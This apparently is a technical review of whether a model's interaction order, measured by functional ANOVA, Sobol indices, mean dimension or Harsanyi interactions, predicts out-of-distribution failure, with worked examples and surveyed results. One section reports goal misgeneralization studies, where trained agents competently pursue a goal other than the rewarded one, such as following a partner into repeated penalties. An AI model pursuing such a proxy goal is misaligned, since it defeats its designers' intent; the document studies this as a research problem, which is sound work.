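# Interaction Order as a Predictor of Out-of-Distribution Failure and Goal Misgeneralization

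## Distribution shift, shortcuts and learned goals

The interaction order of a trained model describes how many inputs the model combines jointly. A model of house prices might add one amount for floor area and subtract another for distance from the city centre. It might also add a premium only when a house is large, central and old. That premium is an interaction, meaning a part of the output that depends jointly on several inputs and cannot be replaced by a sum of parts that each depend on fewer inputs. Its order is three because it involves three inputs. Averaging the order over all parts of the output, with more weight on those that change it more, gives a single number for the model and a spread around it. If these figures revealed in advance which models will break when their data change, engineers could use them as an easy safety test. There are serious arguments for treating a high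 average as a warning sign, but also for treating a low one as a warning sign.

### When the data change

Training adjusts a model until its errors on a set of examples are small. The model is then usually checked on a held-out test set, which contains other examples from the same source. A good score suggests that the model will do about as well on more data of the same sort, but it is little evidence of how the model will do on data from another distribution, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to spot tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% on the original hospitals' slides scored anywhere from about 50% (chance on this task) to 95% on the new hospital's slides.

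Such a change is a distribution shift, and shifts differ in what is new. Sometimes a single input takes a value that training never covered, such as a temperature above any on record. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the appearance of unseen features diversity shift, and measures it as half the total difference in probability between two datasets, counting only features that occur in just one of them.

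Distribution shift can also occur when every value is familiar and only the combination is new. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study this compositional shift with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that vary in the kind of bird and the kind of background. Their training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. Such cases are hard to avoid because there are more possible combinations than any dataset can cover. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes modern vision systems as trained on a tiny, biased subset of them. In the controlled experiments of *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), more training data of the same kind did not improve performance on new combinations,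 but more varied data did.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a shift in which the dependence between inputs changes but each input's distribution stays the same. A monitor that checks the inputs one at a time does not detect this shift.

The terms overlap in the literature. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "diversity shift", but it produces the shift by cutting a compact region out of the interior of a dataset and testing inside the hole. Such a hole usually removes combinations of values, while each single value still appears elsewhere in the data. For questions about interaction order, this test therefore belongs at least partly with the example of waterbirds on land.

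The remaining kind of shift changes the relation between input and label. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, colour correlates with the label during training, and the correlation reverses at test time. Ye and colleagues call this correlation shift, and they assume that the true labelling rule, which depends on the digit's shape, stays fixed. A model that classifies by shape therefore stays accurate at test time, unlike one that classifies by colour. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) covers concept shift, a harder case in which the correct label for a given input changes. No model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, and no measurement of a model should be expected to predict them.

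Ye and colleagues compared training methods designed for robustness on two groups of benchmarks, one dominated by diversity shift and the other by correlation shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one group. A property that protects a model against one kind of shift may therefore do nothing against another, and a predictor of failure may well have the same limitation.

### Shortcuts and wrong goals

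A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but not on the task the designer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the objects appear elsewhere, because it learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. All three rules (location, size and shape) would do well on a test set with the same layout, so such a test can't show which one the network learned.

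In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, a game-playing agent ran past a coin that the researchers had moved and continued to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, which distinguishes the problem from specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralization also differs from plain incompetence, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, and in training it can follow a partner that knows the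 order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is incompetence. When its partner took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent misgeneralized its goal, following the partner skilfully past every obstacle and collecting repeated penalties that it could observe, although doing nothing would usually have scored about zero. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function. Better engineering can make matters worse because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent that plans more competently towards the wrong goal reaches it more reliably.

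### Adding up evidence and combining it

Some rules add up evidence, with each input contributing its own amount to a score regardless of the other inputs. Other rules require several inputs together, just as a safe with two keys opens only when both are turned.

The waterbirds example shows why the difference could matter under distribution shift. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score, positive for "waterbird", and the scores in training are −4 for a landbird on land, −1 for a landbird on water and +3 for a waterbird on water. If the score is the sum of a bird part and a background part, replacing land with water adds 3 and replacing a landbird with a waterbird adds 4, so a waterbird on land must score 0. If the rule may also include an interaction between bird and background, the fourth score can take any value and the rule will still fit the training data perfectly. Mahajan and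 colleagues prove a more general version. When each attribute contributes a separate additive term to the (log) density of the images, a model that fits the observed combinations exactly is also correct on every combination reachable by this kind of arithmetic, but there is no guarantee for other combinations. The result depends on the additive assumption. If birds and backgrounds interact in the world, the additive rule still assigns a single score to a waterbird on land, but that score is wrong.

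Order also depends on what counts as an input. In the stars and moons example, if the inputs are pixels, the location shortcut has about the lowest order a rule can have, because it only adds the brightness in two corners and subtracts the brightness in the other two. Recognising a shape requires relating pixels to one another. If the inputs are instead the object's horizontal and vertical position, the location shortcut becomes an interaction of order two. Stars and moons both occur at the top and bottom and on the left and right, so neither coordinate alone helps to tell them apart.

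### Two hypotheses

The brittleness hypothesis holds that models relying on high-order interactions fail more under distribution shift because training data covers a smaller share of the possible input combinations. For example, three inputs with ten possible values each have thirty individual values but a thousand triples. Five hundred examples can show a model every individual value many times, but at most half of the triples. The model therefore has less data on each triple, and a shift that recombines the input values will produce triples it has never seen.

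Direct evidence on the brittleness hypothesis is scarce. The nearest comes from Dimitriadis and colleagues, who built a model whose terms each involve at most two inputs. They compared it with LightGBM, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees and can represent higher-order interactions. On 40 datasets, they used an evolutionary search to hold out regions that were hard for the models. The restricted model's performance dropped significantly less from familiar to held-out data (p = 0.006). However, the restricted model also fits smooth curves where decision trees make steps, and they attribute its advantage to this smoothness. The result is compatible with the brittleness hypothesis but cannot isolate the effect of interaction order.

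Under the shortcut hypothesis, by contrast, training favours low-order rules, and these rules are often the shortcuts. Part of this hypothesis has good support. Geirhos and colleagues cite research finding that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, leans towards simple functions. They also note that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Langosco and colleagues expect a similar bias in agents, because a proxy for the intended goal may use simpler features or yield reward more often, which would make it easier to learn.

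*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea quantitative. It models a learner as choosing the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and correct its errors on the training examples. The length of the description is fixed, but the number of bits needed for corrections grows with the dataset, so the learner chooses a simple, less accurate rule when examples are few and a more complex, accurate one when they are many. Networks trained on a variant of Colored MNIST followed this pattern, relying on colour when data were few and switching to the shape of the digit when data were plentiful. Across configurations, the predicted dataset size for the switch correlated at 0.976 with the observed size.

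An unreliable cue can also be more complex than the reliable one. In another setting of the same experiments, Marty and colleagues added watermarks, small pixel patterns that revealed the label in training but took many examples to memorise. The networks relied on the digits when trained on a moderate amount of data and on the watermarks when trained on more, so extra data made them less robust.

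Simplicity, as Marty and colleagues measure it, means that a rule takes few examples to learn, while order is the number of inputs that act together. Simplicity and low order may often go together, but a single-input curve with many wiggles has order one and is not easy to learn. Results about simplicity bias therefore apply to the shortcut hypothesis only if we also assume that simple rules tend to have low order. The hypotheses are also compatible, since a model could fail by either route, depending on the shift. In that case, average order alone would rank models poorly, because whether low or high order is dangerous would depend on a change in the data that nobody has seen yet.

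### What a predictor has to do

A useful predictor must be computable before the shifted data arrive. Interaction order meets this requirement in principle, because computing it takes only the model and a distribution of inputs, which the training data can supply. Brown and Young (2026) apply the same requirement to goals in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They ask which of two objects an agent will seek in an unfamiliar maze, given only a description of how it was trained. A model with a few parameters predicted these preferences well, so such forecasts are possible at least in a toy environment.

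The predictor must also provide information that ordinary test accuracy doesn't. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data for thousands of models, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points fell almost on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a new collection of the same kind, the line explained 99.5% of the variance. On such shifts, any measure that tracks test accuracy will look like an excellent predictor, even if it adds no information beyond test accuracy.

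A test of whether interaction order predicts out-of-distribution failure should first remove the part of that failure explained by accuracy on familiar data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) made this adjustment for language models judging whether one sentence follows from another. It recorded accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets at many points during training, fitted a curve predicting shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy, and kept the residuals, which measure how much better or worse the model did than the curve predicted. Interaction order would have to correlate with residuals like these on more than one shifted test set, because the paper found that residuals on two sets could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. One of the models scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7%, no better than chance,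 on another.

A better predictor could help where test accuracy is uninformative, as with the tumour slides, or misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when enough of the training labels were wrong and the models fitted them anyway, models with higher accuracy on the familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data.

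## Measuring order with functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

A function can be split into single-input effects and interactions in more than one way. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2). The effect of x₁ alone is positive in the first version and negative in the second, and the interaction also differs. Without a rule for choosing between such versions, a model has no definite interaction order.

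Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits the output into parts, each defined by averaging over a reference distribution of inputs. The standard form assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Real inputs are usually correlated, so the standard form has to be modified for them.

### Splitting the output

The first component is a constant, the average output. The component for a single input is the average output given that input's value, minus the constant. For a pair, it is the average output given both values, minus the constant and the two single-input components. The same recipe works for larger sets. For any set of inputs u,

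f_u(x_u) = E[f(x) | x_u] − Σ f_v(x_v)

Here x_u stands for the values of the inputs in u, E averages over the other inputs, and the sum runs over every proper subset v of u, including the empty set. With d inputs there are 2^d components, which add up to f exactly.

Suppose the output is 1 if the safe opens and 0 if not, where the safe opens only when both keys turn, and each key turns half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 0.25. When the first key turns, the safe opens half the time, so the first key's component is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. When it does not turn, the safe never opens, so the component is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The second key's component is calculated the same way. The interaction is the output minus the average and both keys' components.

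| Keys turned | Output | Constant | First key | Second key | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs while the others stay fixed. In the table, the interaction is positive and negative equally often, whether or not the first key turns. It follows that any two components are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The variance of the output, V, is therefore the sum of the variances of the components:

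V = Σ V_u

For the safe, the three non-constant components each have a variance of 0.0625. These variances add up to 0.1875, the variance of an output that equals 1 a quarter of the time.

The zero-average condition also makes the decomposition unique, and omitting it can greatly inflate a model's order. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman, 2022) re-examined an earlier additive model that seemed to need an interaction among all eight inputs of the pumadyn dataset. Lu and colleagues suspected that high-order terms were absorbing lower-order effects, and they demonstrated this on a function of two inputs. With the condition imposed, two single-input components and one pairwise component explained over 99% of the variance in pumadyn, with no loss of accuracy.

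### From components to an average order

A Sobol index is one component's share of the variance, S_u = V_u / V. The Sobol indices of all the non-constant components sum to one, so they behave like probabilities. Adding up the indices of all components with k inputs gives p_k, the share of variance at order k, and these shares form the order distribution. Owen (2003), in *The Dimension Distribution and Quadrature Test Functions*, introduced it as the "dimension distribution" in work on numerical integration, where functions with few effective dimensions can be easier to handle. The mean of this distribution is the mean dimension,

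M = Σ k p_k

and its variance (or standard deviation) is the order spread.

The safe has two thirds of its variance at order one and one third at order two, so its mean dimension is 1.33. Order one has the larger share, even though the safe opens only with both keys, because turning one key raises the chance of opening from zero to a half. Functional ANOVA attributes this average effect to the single key and counts only the remainder as interaction.

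The answer also depends on how often the keys turn. If each turns 10% of the time, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance and the mean dimension is 1.82. If each turns 90% of the time, the interaction accounts for 5% and the mean dimension is 1.05, even though the safe is the same. A distribution shift can thus change a model's mean dimension without changing the model, so comparing two models makes sense only under the same reference distribution.

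### Estimating the mean

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and so 2^3072 components, far too many to compute. The mean dimension does not require them one by one. It can be had from the total indices. The total index of input i, written T_i, is the variance of all components that contain i, whatever their order. A component with k inputs appears in k total indices, so adding up all the total indices counts it k times:

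T₁ + T₂ + … + T_d = Σ |u| V_u

where |u| is the number of inputs in u. Dividing by V gives the mean dimension. For the safe, each key has a total index of 0.125 (its own component plus the interaction), and 0.25 / 0.1875 is again 1.33.

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, combine this identity with an estimator that Jansen published in 1999. Draw a random input and run the model. Replace the value of input i with a fresh random draw, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs equals the total index:

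T_i = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced))²]

This works because components without input i are the same in both runs and cancel. A component that contains i takes two uncorrelated values with mean zero, so its expected squared difference is twice its variance. In the safe example, replacing the first key changes the outcome only if the second key is turned and the new draw differs from the old one. This happens a quarter of the time, so half the expected squared difference is 0.125, as before.

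Hahn and colleagues estimate that the method needs around d(N + 2) model calls for N sampled inputs. For the small picture and 1,000 samples, that is about three million calls, which is many but feasible for a small network. They also adapted the method to a fixed dataset by taking each replacement value from another randomly chosen example. This avoids having to specify a distribution for each input, but the result is a true mean dimension only when the inputs are independent.

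### Estimating the spread

Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, gave identities for the mean dimension and for higher moments of the order distribution. For the second moment, the trick of counting components works again, this time with pairs of inputs. Let T_ij be the variance of all components that contain both i and j. A component with k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so summing T_ij over all pairs and dividing by V gives the mean of k(k − 1)/2 under the order distribution. If Q is this mean, then

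order variance = 2Q + M − M²

Estimating T_ij takes four runs of the model for each sampled input: unchanged, with i replaced, with j replaced, and with both replaced. The estimator adds the outputs of the first and last runs and subtracts the other two. Any component that lacks i or j cancels. A component that contains both contributes four uncorrelated values, each with variance V_u, so T_ij is a quarter of the average squared result.

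The spread is harder to estimate well than the mean. The small picture has about 4.7 million pairs of inputs, so one would have to sample pairs at random and scale up the result. The formula also subtracts the square of the mean, which magnifies errors in the mean. If the mean dimension is 50, a 1% error in it changes the estimated variance by about 50.

### Inputs of plus or minus one

The decomposition is especially simple when every input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any function of such inputs has a unique Fourier-Walsh form, a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs:

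f(s) = c + Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ K_ijk s_i s_j s_k + …

Each product multiplied by its coefficient is one functional ANOVA component, and the component's variance is the coefficient squared. If the coefficients are known, one can therefore compute the order distribution directly from them.

The mean dimension can be computed by flipping inputs. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) take half the difference between the output at s_i = +1 and at s_i = −1, square it and average it over random settings of the other inputs. The result is the total index of input i, also called its influence. The sum over all inputs is the total influence, and dividing it by the variance gives the mean dimension. In a majority vote among three people, for example, each vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The three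 influences add up to 1.5 and the variance is 1, so the mean dimension is 1.5.

Demyanenko and colleagues proposed measuring real networks with such random inputs, because the true distribution of a dataset is unknown. They call the result the Boolean mean dimension and treat it as a proxy. It is well defined and takes little compute to estimate, but it describes how the network responds to random noise, which may differ from how it responds to photographs.

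### What the mean hides

In the function 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂x₃x₄, with inputs of plus or minus one, the single-input term has variance 0.64 and the triple has variance 0.36. The total variance is 1, so the mean dimension is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 1.72. The total indices, 0.64 for x₁ and 0.36 for each of the other inputs, also sum to 1.72. The three pairs inside the triple each have T_ij = 0.36, so Q is 1.08 and the order variance is 2.16 + 1.72 − 2.96 = 0.92.

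A function with 28% of its variance at order one and 72% at order two, such as 0.53x₁ + 0.85x₂x₃ (coefficients rounded), also has a mean dimension of 1.72, but its order variance is only 0.20. The mean dimension can't distinguish the two functions, and it suggests that both rely mostly on pairs, although the function with the triple has no pair component. A shift that produced new triples from familiar pairs could disrupt 36% of that function's variance but would not affect the other function.

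The spread separates these two functions, but two numbers still can't describe a whole distribution, and they don't identify which inputs interact. A model that combines several pixels of a bird's shape and one that combines several pixels of a watermark could have exactly the same order distribution.

Weighting by variance also hides rare events. Suppose a model's output is x₁, plus 5 whenever ten other inputs all equal +1. This happens on average once in 1,024 random inputs, and the extra term then outweighs x₁. Yet the mean dimension is only about 1.10, which would be little warning if the ten inputs were all +1 much more often after deployment.

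Finally, the mean dimension depends on which output one chooses to decompose. A majority vote among 101 people has a mean dimension of about 8, while the vote count has a mean dimension of exactly 1 because it is a sum of the individual votes. For a classifier, one can analyse a score, a probability or the final decision. Hahn and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Mean dimensions from studies that chose different outputs are not directly comparable.

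### Checks against known answers

The Ishigami function is a standard test for methods of this kind because its decomposition is known exactly. It has three independent inputs, spread evenly between −π and π:

f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

*Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) attributes 31.4% of the variance to x₁ alone, 44.2% to x₂ alone and 24.4% to the interaction of x₁ and x₃. x₃ has no effect by itself because its contribution changes sign with sin x₁ and averages to zero. The mean dimension is 1.24 and the order variance is 0.18.

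Hahn and colleagues trained a small network on samples of this function and computed the mean dimension of the network instead of the formula. Over 20 repetitions it averaged 1.241, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. Adding seven irrelevant inputs and retraining gave similar results. They also trained a network to imitate a simulator of radioactive leakage from a waste store. The simulator has 12 inputs and strong interactions. The network's mean dimension was slightly above 2, and its total indices matched earlier results from the simulator itself.

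The estimator works, at least with a few independent inputs and a network that fits well, but the same checks show a problem with using it to predict failure. If two models give nearly the same outputs across the reference distribution, they have nearly the same components. With only a few inputs, they also have nearly the same mean dimension, which here is the mean dimension of the function they learned. With thousands of inputs, their mean dimensions can differ more, because an error that makes up 0.1% of the variance but has order 1,000 adds about 1 to the mean. Without such high-order errors, interaction order can distinguish two accurate models only if the reference distribution includes inputs on which they disagree, such as combinations that are absent from the training data.

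A low mean dimension is also limited evidence about what a network has learned, because untrained networks can have one too. In another experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 200 independent inputs to untrained networks with random weights. The mean dimension was 1.86 for networks using ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and 1.05 for networks using the smoother tanh curve. The interactions come from the activation functions. In the first layer of the network trained on the Ishigami data, the average mean dimension was 1.008 before the activation function and 1.189 after it.

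*Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) studies functions that depend on their inputs only through weighted sums, as a single neuron does. If the inputs are normally distributed and the function's slope is limited, the mean dimension stays bounded however many inputs there are. Functions with a jump have no such general guarantee, and the result depends on how sparse the function is. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2023) studies functions that respond to the distance between an input and a centre. It shows that one common family becomes almost purely additive as inputs are added, whereas the Gaussian family can have any mean dimension from 1 to d, the number of inputs. A mean dimension near 1 in a network with thousands of inputs is therefore not by itself evidence that training found a simple rule, and an untrained network of the same design is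 a useful baseline.

### Networks with the decomposition built in

One can also fit an additive model to a trained network's predictions. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides each input's range into bins and fits single-input and pair effects. It groups all effects above order two into a remainder, so it can identify interacting pairs but cannot give the order distribution.

Limmer and colleagues build a network whose components are available from the start. They train it so that its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to each input, matches the data, rather than its output. That derivative serves as the model, and because integration undoes differentiation, integrating it only requires running the network at the corners of the input range. With five inputs, a full integral takes 32 evaluations, compared with 10,000 or more for ordinary numerical methods. The averages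 in the functional ANOVA recursion are integrals of this kind, so a single trained network yields every component of every order. On the Ishigami function, its estimated shares of the variance were 30.5%, 43.9% and 25.6%, close to the true ones.

Neural-ANOVA can also show how much each order contributes. On a seven-input model of a piston, the typical test error was 0.039 with single-input components only, 0.016 with pairs added, 0.0030 with triples and 0.00025 with sets of four. The full network fits almost perfectly, so the square of each error is roughly the variance above that order, which gives the upper part of the order distribution. But the number of corners doubles with each input, and repeated differentiation is slow. Limmer and colleagues report satisfactory speed and stability up to about ten inputs. On a small eight-input concrete dataset, the network was clearly less accurate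 than an ordinary one.

ANOVA-TPNN, a network by Park, Kong and colleagues, handles more inputs by limiting the interaction order. It builds each component from products of single-input functions, each shifted to average zero, so the products automatically satisfy the zero-average condition. On three test functions, Park and colleagues scored how well the network ranked real components above spurious ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. It scored 1.00, 0.94 and 0.96. A neural additive model without the condition scored 0.33, 0.31 and 0.38, all below chance.

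The drawback of ANOVA-TPNN is that someone must list its components before training. Fifty inputs have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so in practice it stops at order two. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian-TPNN, which searches for the components instead. One of its search steps copies an existing component and adds an input, so it can reach higher orders without trying every combination.

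The search helps on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 inputs in which the label depends on interactions among a few of them. Bayesian-TPNN scored 0.854 and ANOVA-TPNN scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. Bayesian-TPNN's most important component combined four inputs. But its scores for finding the true triples in three artificial functions were uneven, at 0.74, 0.97 and 0.66.

*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) learns the sets by ordinary gradient descent. Its building blocks start out using nearly all the inputs, and training concentrates each block's weight on a few of them. On three test functions whose largest interactions had orders 4, 4 and 5, the largest sets it learned had 5.0, 4.6 and 5.8 inputs on average. These are maximum orders, which count a set in full however little it affects the output, so they are not comparable with a mean dimension. SCAN does not satisfy the zero-average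 condition during training, so its components become well defined only after a separate conversion step. This step takes a few seconds for 100 inputs, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the learned sets.

Park and colleagues also used SCAN to predict which breast cancer patients would respond to treatment from the activity of 12,502 genes. SCAN could include higher-order interactions, but the final model had 53 single-gene components, seven pairs and only one triple. On a separate group of patients it scored 0.726, and a competing model limited to pairs scored 0.714. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is little evidence that interactions above pairs improved the predictions.

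SCAN's temperature setting, which controls how many inputs each block can combine, may be its most useful feature for testing the brittleness and shortcut hypotheses. Raising the final temperature allows higher-order components and usually improves prediction. A researcher could vary this setting to train models of different order on the same data, then compare their performance when the data change.

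## Other quantities called interaction order

Much of the evidence about interaction order in neural networks uses measures from cooperative game theory rather than Sobol indices. Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs and the winnings are its output. Researchers also use the word "order" with these measures, but it refers to different quantities, so the same function can have a low order by one measure and a high order by another.

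### Harsanyi interactions

A Harsanyi interaction is the effect that appears only when every input in a set is unmasked. Masking an input means replacing it with a fixed baseline, such as a grey patch in a picture or a blank token in a sentence. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs". The four words together mean heavy rain, and masking any of them removes that meaning. A network that has learned the idiom may therefore have an interaction of order four.

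Write v(T) for the model's output when only the inputs in T are unmasked. The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a pair, this is the output with both inputs, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In the example of the safe with two keys, with "not turned" as the baseline, it equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and neither key has an effect alone. The safe is thus a single interaction of order two, whereas functional ANOVA put two thirds of its variance at order one.

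*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves that these interactions add up to the model's exact output on every masked version of an input. The interactions describe only that input, so to get an order for the whole model, a researcher has to add up the effects at each order and average over many examples.

Some studies also use OR interactions, which take effect when at least one input in the set is unmasked. This makes the order ambiguous, because "A or B" is one OR interaction of order two but also equals A + B − AB, which has two effects of order one and one of order two. Chen and colleagues tried choosing the version with the smallest total effect. Two runs on the same language model, from different starting points, then shared only 21% of their strongest interactions, so they now favour interactions that several networks have in common.

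### Context order

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, use a measure that always concerns a pair of inputs, i and j. They leave a set S of m other inputs visible, mask the rest, and calculate how much the pair adds beyond the sum of its separate effects:

Δ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The pair's multi-order interaction is the average over all sets S of size m. Deng and colleagues call m the order, but m is the number of background inputs, so "context order" is a clearer name.

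A product of two inputs shows the difference. Its multi-order interaction is the same at every context size, because the subtraction leaves the same value whatever else is visible. In a picture with 200 patches, the product's interaction would be as large at context order 198 as at context order 0, although only two patches interact.

The table compares the measures on three functions of three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The game-theoretic columns are for the case where all three inputs equal 1, with 0 as the baseline. XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs equal 1.

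| Function | Functional ANOVA: share of variance | Harsanyi interactions | Interaction of x₁ and x₂ at context order 0, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all three | 3/7 at order 1, 3/7 at order 2, 1/7 at order 3 | 1 for the triple | 0, then 1 |
| XOR of all three | All at order 3 | 1 for each input, −2 for each pair, 4 for the triple | −2, then 2 |
| x₁x₂ (x₃ unused) | 2/3 at order 1, 1/3 at order 2 | 1 for the pair | 1, then 1 |

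AND is a single Harsanyi interaction of order three, but its mean dimension is only 12/7, or about 1.71, because each input on its own changes the average output. XOR, by contrast, has only an order-three interaction in functional ANOVA, because knowing one or two of the inputs gives no information about the output. But it has Harsanyi effects at all three orders. Switching on any single input from the all-zero baseline changes the output from 0 to 1, which creates effects at order one, and the effects at orders two and three correct for these.

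Context order is related to Harsanyi order because Δ(S) is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of every set made up of i, j and zero or more inputs from S. Raising the context order therefore adds larger sets without removing the smaller ones, so a strong interaction at high context order may come entirely from the pair i and j.

The pattern across context orders can also be misleading. Suppose a model computes the XOR of three inputs and ignores the other n − 3. For any two of those three inputs, the multi-order interaction is −2 + 4m/(n − 2). Its magnitude is largest when almost nothing or almost everything is visible, and it is zero halfway between. Deng and colleagues report a similar U shape in real networks. This doesn't show that those networks combine either very few inputs or nearly all of them, since a function of three inputs produces the same shape.

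### What masking does

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that Harsanyi interactions and functional ANOVA components come from the same subtraction. Functional ANOVA averages the hidden inputs over a reference distribution. When that distribution is a single point, the baseline, averaging the hidden inputs means replacing them with their baseline values, and the components at a given input are its Harsanyi interactions.

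The XOR example confirms this. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces each hidden bit with a fair coin flip instead of a zero, and the effects at orders one and two vanish. It also shows that the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over all context orders, still gives every pair a score of plus or minus 1/4, although no pair interacts and the score comes from the three-way interaction.

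The main objection to masking is that masked inputs are unlike the training data. A model's response to a sentence with most of its words blanked out may reveal little about how it processes ordinary sentences. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that outputs on texts with very few words left are hard to predict. One classifier of abusive comments gave the same label throughout the masking for 86% of samples. Fumagalli and colleagues note that random replacements can also be a problem because they break the dependencies between inputs and so produce combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

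One remedy is to train the model on masked examples. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tested whether masked texts were distinguishable from familiar ones. They consistently passed as familiar only after the model was fine-tuned with masking. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the measurements apply to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

Users of these measures have two replies. Aghilar and colleagues argue that the aim is to audit what a deployed model does when some of its inputs are replaced, so the choice of replacement is part of the definition. They also test how much that choice affects the results. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, argue that odd responses to particular masks mostly average out over the very large number of possible masks.

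Averaging reduces random error in quantities that are averages, such as the mean output when half the inputs are visible. But a single Harsanyi interaction of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output has an independent error, the error in the result is 32 times the error in one output. Averaging also cannot remove a consistent effect of blank tokens on the output.

The auditing reply is stronger when the aim is to predict out-of-distribution failure, because we then want to know how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. But a picture with grey patches is only one kind of unfamiliar input. A model might handle it badly and have no trouble with a waterbird on land, or the reverse.

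### The dispute over proteins

Biologists have disagreed over the same choice of reference. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and experimenters can swap several of them in many combinations and measure how well each variant works. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) reanalysed 20 such experiments, each with 32 to 160,000 possible variants. Its "reference-free" method defines every effect as an average over all variants, as functional ANOVA does. Single amino acids explained a median of 91% of the variance in held-out variants, and adding pairs raised this to 96%. Triples added at most four percentage points.

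Earlier studies had reported many more high-order interactions. Park and colleagues attributed the difference to methods that measure each effect relative to one reference protein, in which errors accumulate with every subtraction.

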